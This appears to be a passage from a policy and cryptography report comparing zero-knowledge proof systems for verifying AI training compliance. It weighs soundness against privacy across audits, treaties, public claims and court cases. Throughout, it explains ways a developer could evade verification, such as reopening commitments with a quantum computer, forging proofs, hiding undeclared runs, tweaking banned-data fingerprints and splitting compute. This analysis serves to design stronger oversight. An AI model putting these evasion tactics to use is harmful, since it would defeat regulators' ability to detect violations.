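Suppose the inspector replaces zkLLMPoT's proof system with a quantum-resistant one but keeps the old Pedersen commitments. A developer with a quantum computer can wait for the challenge text, fine-tune a copy of the model on it, and open the old commitment to the new weights. The new proof is valid, and the score is correct for the fine-tuned copy, but the developer chose those weights after seeing the challenge and may have deployed different ones.

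A billion weights in a roughly square table would fill about 32,000 rows and as many columns. Every row uses the same public points, one for each column, so one discrete logarithm per column would let the developer replace all the weights. A single logarithm, relating one column's public point to H, would let the developer change that column's weight in every row. The developer could then try to train just those 32,000 weights on the inspector's text. A hash commitment would prevent both attacks.

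Timestamping the Pedersen commitment would not help here either. A proof finished before anyone could compute discrete logarithms would remain valid, but after that the inspector could not reuse the old commitment for a new challenge, even though reusing commitments across audits is one of zkLLMPoT's advantages.

### Systems based on hashes

Garg and colleagues use no elliptic-curve operations. They use MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates a group of parties (128, for example) that each hold a share of the secrets and carry out the training together. The prover commits to a record of what each party would see, and the verifier picks some of the parties at random and checks that their records are consistent. A false computation leaves inconsistencies that the verifier will probably find, while the shares of only a few parties reveal nothing about the secrets.

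Opening whole records would make the proof too long, so the prover uses succinct proofs for the ordinary arithmetic, based on hashes and FRI, the low-degree test that STARKs use. It reveals only the masked values the verifier needs to check operations such as rounding. Computing discrete logarithms does not help a cheater with any of these steps.

The researchers chose hashes mainly for speed. They considered Groth16 infeasible for this task because it would need too much memory. The drawback is the proof's size, up to 350 megabytes, but an inspector checking only one model could easily store that.

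STARKs are another hash-based option. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025), which is about proving the calculations that update a network's weights, lists them among its subjects.

Kaizen is harder to classify because its abstract mentions "aggregatable polynomial commitment schemes", which could rest on either curves or hashes. Its proofs are between one and two megabytes, larger than those of many curve-based systems, but that doesn't rule out curves, since zkLLMPoT's curve-based proofs are ten times larger still. If Kaizen's commitments failed, one forged final proof could replace the entire training history, because each proof confirms all the earlier ones.

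### Whether past proofs stay private

An ordinary sumcheck is not zero-knowledge. In the toy example, the verifier could compute both weights from g(t) because the inputs 3 and 5 were public: 3w₀ = 6 gives w₀ = 2, and 5w₁ = 35 gives w₁ = 7. In a real layer, each message is a sum over many weights, so it reveals much less, but still some information. A zero-knowledge sumcheck adds random masks to prevent this leak.

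The zero-knowledge theorem for zkDL assumes that the prover uses both masked sumchecks and blinded commitments. The paper spells out the unmasked version of the protocol and does not state which version its experiments timed. The theorem is also limited to computational zero-knowledge against an inspector who follows the protocol. Blinded Pedersen commitments hide their contents perfectly, so a masked transcript may well stay private under a discrete-log attack, but the theorem does not establish this.

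zkLLMPoT's appendix first gives a commitment without blinding, which would let anyone who guessed a row of weights confirm the guess. It then adds a fresh random multiple of H to each row, which makes the commitments perfectly hiding. The introduction mentions blinding as a feature of the prototype, but the account of the experiments does not state whether the timings include it.

A leak may remain even with blinding. According to the appendix, an opening reveals only the value opened, but that value, like w(4) = 22 in the example, gives an equation about the weights. The appendix describes a mask for the sumcheck messages but none for these values. A proof for a 1.3-billion-parameter model contains up to about 1,900 sumchecks and similar tests. A few equations from each would be far too few to reconstruct the weights, but they would be enough to confirm, without a quantum computer, that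 a stolen copy was genuine.

ZkAudit's proofs get their zero-knowledge from halo2, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state is perfectly zero-knowledge against honest verifiers. The commitments rely on hashes, so their hiding is only computational. The security analysis adds a salt to the weights but mentions none for the training records, whose commitments the developer also publishes. Since the protocol requires a hiding commitment, an implementer should also salt the records so that no one can test guesses against the published commitments.

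In the system by Garg and colleagues, rounding adds a small statistical error to the zero-knowledge guarantee because the prover reveals the sum of a secret number and a random mask drawn from a much larger range. If that range is a trillion times larger, the sum gives even an attacker with unlimited computing power an advantage of about one in a trillion. Hash commitments hide the remaining secrets, so the guarantee is computational overall, but the ability to compute discrete logarithms would not weaken it.

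| System | What is proved | Commitment | Soundness after a discrete-log break | Privacy of past proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training run, logistic regression | Hash-based, with FRI | Holds | Holds while the hash is secure |
| zkDL | Training steps of a neural network | Pedersen, in Hyrax layout | Fails, and old commitments no longer bind | Probably holds with all masks; use of masks in the timed version unstated |
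| Kaizen | All training steps, recursively | Polynomial commitments; type unstated in the abstract | Depends on the type | Zero-knowledge; grade unstated in the abstract |
| ZkAudit | Training steps, then any agreed audit function | Hashes for data and weights; KZG or inner-product commitments inside the proofs | Proofs fail, but commitments to data and weights still bind | Holds for the proofs; unsalted records can be guessed |
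| Tan and colleagues | Closeness to the best model for the data | Any suitable scheme | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model's score on text chosen afterwards | Pedersen, in Hyrax layout | Fails, and the order of commitment and challenge loses its force | Blinded commitments hold; opened values may leak equations; blinding in the timings unstated |

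## Which property matters for proving training compliance

Against an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms, a pairing-based proof still protects the developer's secrets but no longer protects the inspector from false claims. A fully masked STARK protects both the developer and the inspector as long as its hash function remains secure. The choice between them depends on which failure would do more harm, which in turn depends on who uses the proof and for how long.

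### Who attacks whom

Liang and colleagues use the usual threat model for proofs of training. The developer is malicious, so it may break any rule to get a false claim accepted, for example by swapping in different weights. The auditor is semi-honest, meaning it checks the proof properly and reports the result truthfully, but may try to extract the weights or data from what it sees. Both have limited computing power.

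Other work makes different assumptions about whom to trust. *ZKBoost* also requires zero-knowledge against a malicious verifier, who may depart from the protocol. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead assumes that the verifier can be trusted with the full initial state of the training run, but that the trainer and the program that makes the proof may collude. A national regulator might deserve that trust, but hardly any government would trust a rival with the same information.

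If the developer and inspector relied on pairing-based proofs, a quantum computer would help a developer trying to cheat far more than an inspector trying to learn secrets. The inspector could exploit only mistakes in the proofs, careless commitments or recorded file transfers.

Honest developers would also suffer if soundness failed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant parties show that they comply. Without soundness, a developer that had kept every rule could no longer distinguish itself from one that had forged its proof. It could also be falsely accused if an inspector accepted proofs from whistleblowers, because anyone with the trapdoor could forge a proof that the dataset behind the developer's commitment contained a banned record.

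### What proposals for AI agreements ask of a proof

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements generally call for both kinds of protection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) aims to let parties attest to properties of a training run without compromising the system's security or proprietary information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that would show that one side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) seeks methods that are confidential, which is close to zero-knowledge, and that work even against states determined to hide violations, which is close to soundness.

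Discussions of quantum computers often overlook the distinction between soundness and zero-knowledge. In their overview of cryptography, Harack and colleagues expect the methods they rely on to remain workable once new algorithms have replaced the vulnerable ones. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) lists "post-quantum security" as one of five properties a proof system needs for checking AI. Groth16 would not meet that requirement, even though its old proofs would still keep their secrets hidden. Replacing the algorithms is good advice for new proofs, but it does not help a developer or an inspector identify which of their old files are at risk.

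*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a detailed design and analyses its soundness and zero-knowledge separately. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An inspector would later pick random steps, and the developer would prove that it carried them out as declared.

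The paper's soundness bound adds up the probabilities of the ways a cheater could succeed, such as reopening a commitment, breaking the proof system or escaping the sampled checks. The sampling term is the largest. If 1% of the steps are false and the inspector checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But with the same number of checks, a single false step in a run of a million would escape 99.9% of the time. The paper describes its zero-knowledge as computational only.

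The bound has no separate term for a quantum attacker. The design uses hash commitments, with RISC Zero as its reference proof system, so an attacker who could compute discrete logarithms would gain little unless the inspector relied on an optional Groth16 wrapper. The inspector's signature, which fixes the record before sampling starts, would also have to resist quantum attack. Otherwise the developer could see which steps the inspector had chosen, then rewrite the record and forge the signature.

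The design also shows that soundness can depend on keeping a secret. The inspector commits to a random seed before training and reveals it afterwards. The seed determines which steps the inspector checks, so a developer that learned it early could cheat only on steps that would not be checked.

### The argument for putting soundness first

The argument has three premises:

1. The inspector asks for a proof in order to catch false claims.
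2. The developer has a motive to make false claims and may have the means to forge a proof.
3. Once the developer can forge proofs, an accepted proof says nothing about whether it complied.

If all three hold, a proof that has lost its soundness is useless to the inspector, but a sound proof that leaks private information can still show that the training complied. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that proofs without zero-knowledge are useful for showing that someone performed a public computation honestly.

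The second premise is most plausible for states, which have the money to build a quantum computer and reasons to keep it secret. It is nearly as plausible for some companies. Google develops both AI models and quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers an inspector would most want to check, announced in December 2026 that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, so a prover can evidently learn of a weakness before its verifier does.

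Forgery would also remove the proof's deterrent effect. Suppose a developer would gain 10 million dollars by cheating and lose 90 million if caught. Cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Requiring a sound proof raises that chance far above 10%. If the developer can forge the proof and the inspector has no other check, the chance is zero, so even a larger fine would not deter cheating.

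The third premise is about the proof alone, but inspectors may have other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and devices that monitor chips. A forged proof might contradict an employee's report or a power meter's readings. An inspector with more of this evidence relies less on the soundness of any one proof.

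#### Replacing the verifier and proving again

The obvious objection is that a soundness failure can be repaired, but a leak of secret information cannot. If soundness fails, the inspector can switch to a quantum-resistant system and ask the developer to prove the same statements again.

The repair works only if somebody notices the break and the original records survive. Forged Groth16 proofs look exactly like real ones, so the inspector might accept them for years before learning that anything needed repair.

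Keeping the records is also demanding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes. Copies from 100 steps take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre, but copies from a million steps would take 810 petabytes. The alternative is to keep occasional checkpoints and repeat the steps between them exactly. The developer must then also save the optimizer's state, the order of the data, the random seeds and details of the arithmetic. The arithmetic details matter because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result.

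Data-protection law may also be an obstacle to making new proofs. Balan and colleagues consider proofs of unlearning, which show that a developer has removed particular records from a model and are crucial for complying with laws such as the EU's GDPR. If the developer also deleted those records from its files, it could no longer make a new proof about the whole original dataset.

A cheating developer could benefit from missing records, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a missing record as a failed check rather than picking another sample. An agreement could apply the same rule to old proofs if it specified from the start how long developers must keep their files. The objection is fairly strong given such a rule, hash commitments and enough storage. Otherwise, the inspector might find out about the break but be unable to recover what it lost.

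### The argument for putting zero-knowledge first

The opposing argument starts from the point that a secret can leak long after the inspector has made its decision, as Pappu notes, and that the leak can't be undone.

Developers and states may also refuse to take part if a proof could expose sensitive information, and then there would be no proof to check, however sound the proof system. Liang and colleagues note that institutions may withhold training data and weights from auditors because models can memorise and leak sensitive examples. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off for states between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could have used against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors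 would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

The risk of a future leak can therefore deter states from joining an agreement today. A state deciding whether to join in 2027 has to consider what its proofs might reveal in 2045. A future break in soundness is less of a deterrent, because the parties can plan to change systems before it happens.

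But participation depends on soundness too. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. A government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. A treaty therefore needs both properties to attract participants, and the need for participation is not by itself a reason to put zero-knowledge first.

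#### How long the secrets matter

Weights lose commercial value quickly, which weakens the case for protecting them for decades. By the time an attacker extracted a 2027 model's weights from a proof, a better model might be available for free. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier over time, as chips improve and algorithms need less computation. They think verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent anyone from reaching a given level of capability, and that it may serve to oversee the newest capabilities until defences catch up.

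This objection doesn't apply to everything the developer wants to hide. A patient whose medical record is in the training data may still want it kept private in 2060, and a publisher may have licensed its archive on the condition that the developer keep it confidential. Weights that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous until there was a good defence against it, even if the weights had no commercial value.

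The size of the secret matters as well as its age. A leaky pairing-based proof is too short to expose a whole model, but it could expose a diagnosis or confirm that a military archive was part of the training data. For a state, such a confirmation might be worse than losing some commercial weights. Long-lasting zero-knowledge therefore matters most for short secrets about people and governments, and least for the weights of ordinary commercial models.

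Even when zero-knowledge comes first, a masked STARK can be used instead of a pairing-based proof, because it hides the same secrets unless someone finds a serious weakness in its hash function. Choosing the STARK means the developer gives up protection against an unknown future attack, while the inspector gains protection against an attack that researchers have already worked out in detail and that needs only suitable hardware. This is usually a good trade, but it is least attractive when the secret must last for decades and the proof will be public.

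### Four uses of a proof

The table assumes that the developer uses well-made hash commitments and that the STARK has all its masks and salts.

| Use | More harmful failure | How long soundness matters | How long zero-knowledge matters | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly domestic audit | Usually a leak | Until the regulator decides, or until the next audit | As long as the data are sensitive | Pairing-based for most companies; STARK for those that might be able to forge |
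| Treaty between rival states | Usually an undetected violation | For the life of the treaty | Decades | STARK |
| Public transparency claim | A leak | While people rely on the claim | Indefinitely, since anyone can keep a copy | Pairing-based |
| Court case years later | A forged proof | Until the dispute ends, unless a timestamp fixes the proof's date | As long as the data are sensitive | STARK |

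#### A yearly domestic audit

A regulator might want to check that a company stayed below a limit on training computation. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations currently relies on developers' own reports. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that audits based on developers' documents risk selective reporting, so even a proof that might be forgeable in ten years would be an improvement.

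The regulator checks each proof when it arrives and can require a different proof system the following year. It can also fine the company and demand its records. A company that forged a proof would have to keep deceiving the regulator by other means, while a leak of customers' data would be permanent. For most companies, a pairing-based proof is therefore adequate for now if it uses a curve stronger than BN254.

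That reasoning is weaker for the few companies that have quantum hardware or AI models capable of finding new attacks on cryptography. The regulator should ask them for STARKs. It could reasonably ask everyone for STARKs if it did not want to judge which companies could forge proofs.

#### A treaty between rival states

Under a treaty, each state is both prover and verifier, so it wants soundness when it checks its rival's proofs and zero-knowledge when it proves its own compliance. Either side may secretly have a quantum computer, and neither can count on a court to make the other hand over its files.

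If a state used forged proofs to hide the development of a decisive military system, its rival might discover the violation too late to respond. A leak could also be serious, and fear of one could keep states from signing the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, though, an undetected violation is usually worse, because it defeats the treaty's purpose and leaves the compliant state at a disadvantage.

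A STARK suits this case because a discrete-log attacker can neither forge it nor read it. The two states might still distrust each other's hash functions. They could use both SHA-256, an American standard, and SM3, a Chinese one, but they would have to decide which property to reinforce:

- If the developer commits to its data separately under each function, it has to break both to substitute other data. An attacker who can recover the contents of either commitment learns the data.
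- If the developer combines the data with a random string, commits to the string under one function and to the result under the other, an attacker has to open both commitments to learn the data. A cheating developer has to break only one to change it.

The first arrangement favours the verifier and the second the prover.

Physical security can also protect secrets for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively ranks evaluation in air-gapped rooms first, with zero-knowledge proofs as the backup in case they mature enough to become the better option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides trust, where they could repeat a small part of a training run without revealing the model.

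States could combine the two approaches by checking a STARK on an isolated machine and letting only "accepted" or "rejected" leave the room. Neither side would then have a copy of the proof to attack if the hash function were later broken. But they also could not show the proof to anyone else, or check it again if they found an error in the verifier.

#### A public transparency claim

A company might publish a proof on its website to support a claim about its model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) mentions Confidential-PROFITT, a system for proving that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or its training data. A bank could use a non-interactive proof of this kind to show that its lending model met such constraints.

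Anyone can download the file, including people who will have much better tools in thirty years, and the bank cannot delete their copies. If the bank later doubts the proof's soundness, it can publish a new proof for the same model. Customers will rely on the claim only while the model is in use. A forged claim could mislead them, but the regulator can still investigate. A pairing-based proof fits well because it is small and, if the bank made it correctly, will never reveal the applicants' records. The bank should timestamp the proof immediately.

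If the model, data and code are already public, the proof does not need to be zero-knowledge, so a STARK without masks would be the simplest choice.

#### A court case years later

A STARK with conservative parameters is the safer choice for a proof that a court first sees in 2036, because a pairing-based proof would be convincing only with a reliable early timestamp.

Zero-knowledge matters less between the developer and the court, because a court can often order the developer to produce documents and restrict who sees them. It still matters if the proof becomes part of the public record. The power to demand documents also makes an old hash commitment especially valuable, because the court can check the dataset it receives against that commitment.

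### What a valid proof about training leaves out

Even a proof with both properties need not give a complete account of what the developer did.

#### Undeclared training runs

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A proof of training helps only with the first task. A developer could prove that it trained one model on clean data while training another at a site the inspector doesn't know about.

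Harack and colleagues explain that showing something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't. Inspectors can make the harder task easier by accounting for a limited resource such as chips. Suppose a developer has declared 10,000 chips, which provide 3.65 million chip-days a year, and its proofs account for 3.3 million. The remaining 350,000 would be enough to run 3,000 chips for almost four months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so the unexplained chip-days could conceal a large-scale run, though the chips might also have been idle. The calculation doesn't cover chips that the developer never declared.

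A proof also does not show where or when a computation took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry about "phantom computations", in which a developer publishes consistent commitments to computations that its chips did not run as declared. They propose that the inspector install devices that record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer's account has to match evidence the developer didn't produce.

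#### False or misleading inputs

Balan and colleagues observe that proofs of training show only that the developer ran the training process honestly on a given set of inputs. They also find that current systems do not fully verify how developers turn raw material into a training set.

In the running example, the developer proves that no record in its dataset is on the inspector's list of banned papers. If the proof compares fingerprints, the developer can change each banned paper's fingerprint by moving one comma. The statement remains true and the proof remains sound, but the model still learns about dangerous pathogens.

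Digital signatures can help establish where some records came from. Balan and colleagues describe cameras that sign photographs as they take them. Editing a photograph invalidates the camera's signature, so the editing software has to sign it again, and everyone has to trust that software. If the signatures rely on elliptic curves, a developer with a quantum computer could forge them on false data, then use a STARK to prove correctly that all the signatures passed.

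*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to know whether a given training transcript is the only feasible one that leads to a model's weights. A developer could prepare an innocent transcript after training. Committing to the data and procedure before training makes this harder, although the developer could still commit to several versions and disclose only one.

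#### Rules that miss their purpose

A developer can obey a rule exactly and still do what the rule was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues note that a limit on training operations or a score on a benchmark may not capture a policy goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a developer could truthfully prove that each of two runs used 9.9 × 10²⁴ and then combine their results. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for a related problem, in which a developer splits its work between declared and undeclared runs. Halving the limit for each would keep the total within the original limit. The same margin would help here if the developer made only two runs, but not if it made ten.

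An inspector can also learn secrets by combining the answers to several questions, even if each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge and reveals only its intended answer. Suppose an inspector may repeatedly ask whether a private number, such as the count of medical records in a dataset, is above some value. If the number is between one and a million, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to determine it. An agreement therefore has to limit which questions an inspector may ask, and how many.

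These gaps affect how much effort to put into the proof system. Baker and colleagues estimate that a verification scheme is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because a rational violator will exploit that part. If inspectors would almost certainly catch a false statement about a declared run but had only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a state that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre. Raising a STARK's security from 96 to 128 bits would leave the state's chance of being caught at about 30%.
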